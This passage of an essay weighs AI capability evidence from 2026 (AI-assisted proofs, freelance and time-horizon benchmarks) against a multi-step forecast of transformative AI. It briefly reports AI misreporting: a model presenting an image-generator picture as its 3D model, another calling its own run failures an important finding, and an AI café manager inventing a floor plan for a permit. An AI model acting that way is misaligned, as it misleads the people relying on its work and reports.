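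To be relevant to practical forecasts, the proof would also need numbers showing that handling situations as long as the ones people actually face is infeasible with the computing power engineers could plausibly have. To be relevant to transformative AI, it would have to concern an ability that the economic change depends on. A machine that designed and tested new drugs ten times as fast as today's laboratories might meet Karnofsky's definition, even if no one would mistake it for a person.

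## Measured performance and the predicted limits of AI

No theorem shows that machines must fall short of people, so the infeasibility claim depends largely on how AI systems perform in tests. One clear success refutes the claim that AI cannot do X, but a failure shows only that one system, with the tools and time it had, could not do X at that point. Repeated failures are better evidence, especially if bigger models and better training make no difference.

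Success at a very hard task does not guarantee success at tasks that people find easier. In 2024, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that if one appeared, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls the remark because an AI had just helped to prove the hypothesis. At about the same time, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on everyday tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard for employees.

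### Three predictions of a limit

In September 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus did not say that AI could never do it, but he evidently did not find the ambition credible. Twenty-six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

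In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, "slop", and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the change mainly to one model, Claude Opus 4.5. Critics had said that agents would first need some new ability, such as learning continually on the job, but Wiblin saw no progress on any of these supposed requirements. Developers had used more data and computing power, and agents made errors less often at each step. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal in long tasks. If all 100 steps of a task must go right, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes it 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable does so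 90% of the time.

Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that AGI is impossible because human environments keep changing, made the most recent prediction. On 9 October 2026 they wrote that well-guarded, constantly renewed tests would show machines failing to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes). The Riemann proof followed six weeks later, and it cannot have been in the training material because no proof was known before then. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that they meant tests drawn from a changing world, which mathematics is not. Their prediction would then stand, but only for open-ended settings.

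Forecasters who expected a proof were also far off about when it would come. Häggström reports that days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the old claim that machines cannot originate anything, because a proof is either valid or not. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, known as the unit distance problem. The model was an ordinary language model that used no mathematical software. According to Wiblin, it listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded. Mathematicians explained afterwards that no person had found the disproof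 first because most of them believed the conjecture, the disproof needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and the work was so tedious that one person who started on the same approach gave up.

In July, Wiblin still considered this ambiguous evidence. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it had used on problems that the model failed to solve, and he knew of practically no case of an AI having a great flash of insight that was new to humanity. He was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics.

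De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, each solving a known open problem. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November.

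In his own account, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. He was working on a way to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and he found the setting in which they might apply to the real one. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". The one example he gives, out of tens, concerns the proof's use of theta lifts, operations that carry one kind of highly symmetric function to another, to study a weighted count of the primes up to X. Claude proposed chaining √X of them together, so that a count up to one million would need a chain of 1,000, a proposal Alpöge expects will astonish other mathematicians.

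That sounds like the kind of insight Wiblin was waiting for, though it is a collaborator's impression. The proof refutes the claim that AI cannot contribute original ideas to the hardest mathematics, but it does not show that Claude would have succeeded without an expert's guidance.

There is no serious doubt that the proof is correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified it within a day:

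1. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

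Sutherland also ran checks with Claude's help, and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

De Toffoli and Duede object that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. A traditional proof is something one mathematician can explain to another, and it gives each reader a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on trusting anyone else. Claude's written explanation is more than 250,000 pages long. It would take about 17 months to read at a page a minute for eight hours a day.

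This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, and it is older than these results. Philosophers had a similar argument after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem. But it is a claim about what people should value, so it does not defend the original prediction about what AI can do. People who doubted that AI could settle the Riemann hypothesis were not predicting that it would do so in a form nobody could follow. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs as the gold standard, and suggest that the flood of AI proofs may lead mathematicians to "articulate a new ideal".

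The new claim may not hold for long either, since Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify the argument. It also matters more to mathematicians than to the economy, because a company can use a correct result that none of its staff understands.

Häggström (2026) describes another replacement in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*. Within a week of the news, a fellow researcher told him that AI lacks real creativity because no AI has ever posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström answers that a question takes years to gain such prestige, while the best models have been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year. Posing good questions is a real ability worth testing, but a fair test would have to judge new questions by something other than fame.

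Others suggested that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, who warns of the dangers of advanced AI, accepted this but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than everyone thinks.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a benchmark from paid freelance work. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers from Upwork, bought samples of their past jobs, and added some projects from elsewhere. The benchmark has 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

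Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job, and the work that the freelancer delivered. An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then decide by majority vote whether its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the original tests, but agreement is easy when nearly all the AI's work fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as that work improves.

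| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest figure, about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the increase comes from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised their work until the work passed its review. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% even with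 more time and software, and in mid-2026 Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as the next best model. Better models therefore probably explain much of the rise.

In October 2025, a sceptic could correctly cite the index as showing that AI agents failed at 97% of real freelance projects. But it was wrong to conclude that present methods could not do such work, as became clear within about a year.

Fable 5.2 still fails at nearly three projects in five. The early failures were often crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and one typical fault was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By mid-2026 the faults were subtler. Fable 5 designed a ring that looked good, but close inspection showed faults in the prongs holding the stone. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D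 model of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the model itself was crude and misshapen. Agents were also weak at transcribing music and playtesting real-time games. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the early failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking requires looking, listening or trying something out.

Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do every remote job, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results.

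### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time t doubles, and h is the model's "time horizon". When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the model succeeds half the time.

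According to Wiblin, horizons doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and have doubled every four months since, or eightfold a year. By July 2026 the best models could often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

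This is strong evidence against the claim that AI cannot do long tasks, but a horizon of a week does not mean AI can do every job that takes a person a week. The original tasks were clearly specified work in software, machine learning and computer security, the kind AI does best. The people who set the times were also new to the code. Wiblin thinks someone who worked with the code every day might in some cases need only a tenth of the time, and a horizon measured against such people would be much shorter.

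Most employers also need more than 50% reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5's time horizon, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.56 (using natural logarithms for the odds). The same curve gives a horizon of about half a minute at 99% reliability, though it may not be accurate that far out. Retrying helps only up to a point because, by METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% chance of success on a group of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

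The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to a 40-hour horizon, the true value could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

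The measure may not work at all outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer to complete.

### Reasons to distrust high scores

Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public code repositories. Leading models scored nearly 80% on it, but OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions had been in the training data.

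Contamination raises a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. The audit covered only problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, a later set that includes private code, leading models at first scored only about 23%. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

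Companies can also choose which results to report. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that some companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. More generally, they invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it their target.

AI graders add another source of error. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human judgements of older models. The grader then passed 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, but human evaluators had passed 6.3%.

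Little of this criticism applies to AI's answers to open mathematical problems. A model could not have memorised a solution, because none existed, and anyone can run the programs that check the answers. One proof is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot solve such problems, even if a company doesn't disclose its failed attempts, though those failures are needed to work out how often AI succeeds.

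Training on test material is much less of a problem for the Remote Labor Index than for SWE-bench Verified and multiple-choice tests of knowledge, whose questions and often answers are on the internet. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, official scores use 230 projects that are not public, and people judge the results. Companies can still train their models on similar work, but a model that becomes good at freelance projects in this way has acquired a useful ability.

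### Well-specified work and messy work

The strongest surviving claim about AI's limits is that AI is good at work with clear instructions and a checkable result, and much worse at work that requires deciding what needs doing. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, AI graders prefer the human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, but results on other tests are very different.

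*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's employees regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but a human colleague would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

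METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In a messier test, the company Andon Labs put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged the electricity and hired two baristas, but also ordered 120 eggs for a café that could not cook them and invented a floor plan for a permit application. After two months, $2,000 of the original $18,000 was left. Many new cafés lose money under human managers too, so this is weaker evidence of AI's limits than Mona's mistakes are. The trial also predates the latest models.

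The way models are trained plausibly explains the gap. Developers train models on code and mathematics by having them attempt a problem many times, checking the results automatically, and reinforcing whatever worked. They can't check a business strategy that way, because the results take months to appear and even then may not show whether the decision was right. Sceptics about present methods have to show that the limit comes from the method, and this explanation, if correct, would do so.

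The Remote Labor Index shows that AI can improve at work that software cannot reliably grade, such as making an animation that a client would accept. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. But the projects come with a clear brief and all the necessary files, so the scores are weak evidence of how AI would do on work where the goal is unclear or the information is scattered across a company.

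Nobody knows how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. Wiblin regards this as one of the main open questions about AGI, and no existing test shows whether the gap in performance between the two kinds of task is growing or shrinking. AI managers have improved, in his words, from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He would change his mind if AI-run shops like Andon Labs' began to make a profit in competition with human managers. Epoch now partly automates one small task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped chart-making from their test.

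## Forecasts that multiply the obstacles

An AI that mastered messy work could still fail to transform the economy by a given date because it cost too much to run, factories could not make enough chips for it, or a war delayed it. One forecasting method is to list such obstacles, estimate the chance of overcoming each one, and multiply those chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this method in 2023 and estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Neither is hostile to the field. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders worked at OpenAI after researching possible successors to the transistor for his doctorate.

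### The ten steps

Transformative AGI here means AI that does nearly all valuable work for no more than $25 an hour, robot bodies included. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Chance | Running total | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that can learn nearly any human task | 60% | 60% | Driving and radiology had resisted years of heavy investment |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% | People learn many skills through decades of practice |
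| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Matching the brain's computation would cost far more |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | The world might need 40 million new ones a year |
| Enough chips and power plants | 46% | 1.1% | Factories and power plants take years to build |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% | Governments would react to threatened jobs and security |
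| No derailment by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% | An expensive superintelligence might advise people to slow down |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% | Most of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% | Biotechnology makes engineered viruses easier to produce |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.40% | A slump would cut investment |

The last five figures are often misread. The 70% for war, for example, is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, which is higher than the chance that no severe war happens. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war at 40% and the chance that such a war would cause a long enough delay at 75%, so the chance of a war causing that delay is 30%.

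The learning step concerns how long an AI would take to learn. An AI chef who refines a soufflé recipe over a hundred attempts, each depending on the last, cannot bake each soufflé any faster than a human chef. If suitable algorithms and hardware arrived only in the late 2030s, an AI that needed as long an education as a human would miss the deadline by decades.

The 46% for chips and power is an average over seven equally likely levels of need, measured in wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips). The chance of success is 98% at the two lowest levels, up to about 100,000 wafers. It falls to 86% at a million wafers, 34% at 10 million, 3% at 100 million, and below 1% beyond that.

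### Where the 16% comes from

The lowest estimate in the list starts from the human brain. Earlier researchers had put the brain's computation as low as 10^15 or 10^16 operations a second, assuming that each of its 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, performs roughly one operation each time it fires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised this about a thousandfold because researchers in 2021 had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single nerve cell. They raised it another hundredfold, to between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second, because a cell that fires once a second computes whether to fire about 100 times a second.

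NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performed about 10^15 useful operations a second for about $2.50 an hour. A machine that matched the brain would therefore need between 100,000 and a million of these chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times too much. Even if the chips were free, the electricity for a million of them would cost about $100,000 an hour.

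Computing power per dollar had been growing by about 27% a year, or nearly fortyfold in 15 years. (The remaining five years were for building the factories.) Nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave ten levels a 10% chance each, from a hundred-thousandth of their figure for the brain to 100,000 times as much. Multiplying each level by the chance of good enough hardware gives the result:

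| Operations a second AGI needs | Chance | Hardware gain needed | Chance of that gain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or fewer | 10% | 10 times | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10^17 | 10% | 100 times | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10^18 | 10% | 1,000 times | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^19 | 10% | 10,000 times | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10^20 or more | 60% | Out of reach | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 15.6%, nearly all of it from the possibility that AGI needs at most a thousandth of the computation they attribute to the brain. So the estimate depends much more on software than on chips, and it also depends on the figure for the brain. In a later online discussion, Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain figure somewhat. He thought lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the estimate.

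### What the total is sensitive to

The ten probabilities have a geometric average of about 58%. Someone moderately more optimistic about every step, with an average of about 79%, would get a joint probability of 10%, which is 25 times the original estimate.

| Change to the estimates | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| No derailments | 1.1% |
| Running costs certain to fall below $25 an hour | 2.5% |
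| Algorithms, fast learning and running costs all certain | 10% |
| The same, with chips and power also certain | 23% |
| All five technical steps certain | 38% |

Even assuming that affordable machine intelligence will exist and will learn quickly, the forecast gives transformative AI only about a 10% chance. Much of the pessimism therefore comes from its estimates for robots, chip supply, regulation and war.

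### Whether the steps should be multiplied

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the way a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a modest probability, and multiplying. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves discuss the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong enough to survive the sixth.

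They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover many routes, and that they did adjust for the success of earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do now. They also ran the same method for 2100 and got 41%. That shows the method can produce a high number, but not that its numbers for 2043 are right.

The chance of A and B always equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A, so some critics were mistaken to object that one may multiply only independent probabilities. But each later estimate must take the earlier successes into account, and this is hard to do by intuition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI research is equally likely to turn out easy or hard, and that each of five steps has a 90% chance if it is easy and 20% if it is hard. Considered alone, each step is 55% likely, and multiplying those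 figures gives 0.55^5, or 5%. The true chance that all five succeed is 30%, because each success is evidence that the research is easy and so raises the chance of the next, from 55% to 77%, 87%, 89% and 90%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's five technical estimates are 60, 40, 16, 60 and 46%, so they don't climb in this way. Later steps may be harder, but one critic found a step where the conditioning does seem to fail. Much of the 30% risk assigned to war depends on Taiwan's dominance in chips, yet the earlier steps already assume that the world has expanded chip production enormously, probably in many countries. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might be too tied to today's factories.

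However, even full correlation among the technical steps raises Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast only to 6%. They suggest that readers who think several steps would succeed or fail together should keep the probability of the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing this for all five technical steps leaves 16%, and multiplying by the 38% chance of avoiding derailments gives 6%. A critic who wants a forecast well above 10% also has to reject the 16% or the derailment estimates.

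A deeper objection is that the steps can compensate for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a smarter AI can manage with clumsier robots. One critic compared the method to asking whether five random quantities are all above average, which happens about 3% of the time, instead of whether their sum is above average, which happens half the time. The calculation behind the 16% accounts for this kind of trade-off between software and hardware, but the rest of the list does so only to the extent that the authors allowed for it intuitively.

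Critics also noticed that the list has five events that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. One critic proposed three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligence, and a boom in investment in the industry. If each has a 5% chance, these alone raise the total to about 14%, and at 1% each they raise it to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including them was "very reasonable" and led to much higher numbers. The calculation is generous, because it assumes that any one of these events would be enough to bring transformative AGI by 2043, even if the technology would otherwise have been decades late. But leaving such events out is a real flaw, and even the 3% total is above the headline estimate of "less than 1%".

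### Learning in parallel and the size of the brain

The 40% estimate for fast learning drew some of the strongest disagreement. A medical student takes years to learn what the professor already knows, but a company can copy a trained AI at once. Thousands of copies can also practise at the same time and pool what they learn. One critic argued that 10,000 copies would surely cut the calendar time for learning at least tenfold, which would be enough.

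Sanders agreed with most of this but thought that contact with the real world would remain a bottleneck. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess within hours because a computer can simulate the board and work out who has won. Self-driving cars had to collect experience on real roads, at a cost of billions of dollars. He found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by massive trial and error on children. His point about swimming lessons is fair, but AI could change the economy without learning every job this way. The 40% matters mainly because the definition requires AI to do nearly all jobs.

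Self-driving cars also came up in the dispute about the brain. If the brain performs 10^20 operations a second and driving uses a tenth of them, a computer that drives should need about 10^19. Existing cars used about 10^14. A critic asked why the difficulties of building these cars should count as evidence that AI is hard, when it would be astonishing, if the estimate was right, that such small computers could drive at all. Sanders called the argument excellent but resisted changing his estimate. He suggested that cars that depend on detailed maps and struggle with unusual situations may be doing only a small part of what a human driver does. This reply lets him keep the estimate, but it also weakens the evidence for it, because it implies that nobody knows how much of the brain a given job requires.

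### The biological anchors forecast

Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 also started from the brain, but it combined the factors differently. Cotra made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, each based on a biological comparison. One guess was the total computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. She then estimated how fast the available computation was growing, counting spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms together, so a surplus in one factor could make up for a shortfall in another.

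Cotra's central estimate fell in the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog retrospective, traces most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more productive each year, but the measured figure was about 200%, meaning efficiency tripled every year. She had forecast the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well.

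| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation, all factors together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

When a forecast covers a very large increase, small differences in the growth rate can change the timing by years. A trillionfold increase, roughly what the forecast had to cover, takes almost 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year and less than 12 years at 10.7 times.

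The mistake arose because Cotra relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

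In 2023, Davidson updated Cotra's model to include AI's contribution to its own development, which moved the central date from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the model was sound and one input was badly wrong. That is somewhat generous, since nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right. But the case shows that one neglected number can produce a low probability for an early date. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the dates many forecasters now consider most likely.

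### The ten steps in late 2026

None of the ten steps is settled. Several have moved since 2023, nearly all towards earlier dates.

| Step | 2023 estimate | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | Moved up: AI does week-long software tasks and 41% of a set of freelance projects, but is still weak at messy work |
| Fast learning | 40% | Moved up where software can check the result, little changed where feedback is slow |
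| Running costs | 16% | Moved up: training efficiency has tripled yearly |
| Robots | 60% | Untouched by tests of AI, which nearly all involve computer work |
| Chips and power | 46% | Moved up: companies have built giant data centres, though far short of the highest needs |
| Regulation, and delay by AI itself | 70% and 90% | Untouched: the authors expected the strongest reaction once AGI was close |
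| War, pandemics, depression | 70%, 90% and 95% | Untouched: none has derailed AI so far, but 16 years remain |

The change in the first step matters most for the debate about present methods. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that AI algorithms were missing something fundamental, and that nobody could say what it was. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI has since improved without a change of paradigm. The main departure from earlier methods came in 2024, when developers had models do more computation before answering.

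The efficiency figures support the optimists' view of running costs. A thousandfold saving takes 26 years if efficiency improves by 30% a year, but a little over six if it triples every year. These figures measure the cost of training a model to a given standard, and running costs need not fall at the same rate, especially if models run for longer on harder problems. Still, a critic observed in 2023 that GPT-4 already wrote text for far less than $25 an hour. Cost may no longer be the main obstacle for work that AI can do, but it is unclear what it will cost to do the work that AI cannot yet do.

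Chip supply is harder to judge. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, but part of that growth comes from cheaper chips and longer runs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that wafer production would have to grow by 58% a year for 15 years to meet a need for 100 million wafers. A few years of heavy investment are not enough evidence that such growth will last.

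Suppose, for illustration, that we now assign 90% to algorithms, 70% to fast learning, 60% to running costs, and 70% to chips and power, and leave the other estimates unchanged. The total probability rises to 6%, fifteen times the published figure. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the steps that recent AI progress has not affected.

### Whether AI will clear the later obstacles itself

Those steps look easier if AI speeds up work on robots, chips and AI itself. Sanders thought this was his biggest disagreement with his critics. He and Allyn-Feuer point out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, yet British income per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s. They also argue that a shortage of brains doesn't hold research back, because there are millions of clever people whom AI companies could hire but don't. Sanders wrote that if AI did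 half the work at a laboratory with 400 staff, the laboratory would produce about as much as 800 people, which would be useful but not revolutionary.

The comparison with hiring leaves out that an AI at human cost could work around the clock, and that a company could copy its best AI researcher thousands of times in an afternoon. But experiments need chips, which the additional researchers would have to share. METR's latest tests offer some support to both sides. AI can do week-long software tasks but designs poor evaluations, which suggests that it is better at carrying out research than at choosing what to work on. An AI that could do both would also be a reason to revise the estimates for robots and chip factories, although someone would still have to build the robots and factories.

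### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its best-known forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, then moved his central estimate for AGI to later dates several times. His colleague Eli Lifland did the same after briefly moving his own estimate earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
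| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo explained in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and then the results of a new one. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the scenario's 2027 with the forecasters' later medians. The forecasters had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, while their medians were the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. A median can be years later than the most likely year, because AGI might take a very long time but cannot arrive in the past.

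Over a longer period, forecasts have mostly moved earlier. Lifland's estimate moved about 25 years earlier between 2021 and January 2026, and Cotra had moved hers to 2040 by 2022. Much of the evidence from 2026 also supports earlier dates, including the growth of METR's time horizons. But these forecasters are predicting highly capable AI, without requiring robots or a workforce that costs $25 an hour. Sanders considered AGI by 2043 much more likely than transformative AGI, so an AGI forecast of 2030 does not directly contradict his 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI.

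The surviving arguments for long timelines are mostly about the physical world. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that six major improvements in chipmaking each took 12 to 40 years to get from first prototype to mass production. They also collected 31 dated predictions of self-driving cars; 27 had already proved too early, and four could not yet be judged. Good demonstrations misled the forecasters because the last rare situations took longer to handle than everything before them. The same could happen with AI agents that succeed at most of a job. Weak links in the economy, such as slow physical experiments, could delay AI's effects further.

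### What a forecast can establish

Such a forecast supports a claim about whether transformative AI, under a particular definition, will arrive by a given date. Its strength is that a reader who disagrees can say which number is wrong and see how correcting it changes the result. It cannot measure the error from what it omits or misjudges, such as another route to transformative AI or a factor that improves ten times faster than anyone assumed.

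If transformative AGI arrives by 2043, a forecaster who said 10% will have given that outcome 25 times as much probability as one who said 0.4%. If it does not arrive, the forecaster who said 0.4% will have given that outcome only about 1.1 times as much probability as the other (99.6% against 90%), so decades of waiting would hardly distinguish the two. Earlier checks are more informative. Sanders wrote in 2023 that self-driving taxis being common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere would fit his view, whereas cars that quickly learned to drive in every country would be a strong reason to expect AGI sooner.

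A list of obstacles can show that transformative AI is infeasible at any date only if at least one of them would remain nearly insurmountable however long people worked on it. The lowest probability that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for any step by 2100 is 75%, for running costs.

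## Economic models in which capable AI changes growth little

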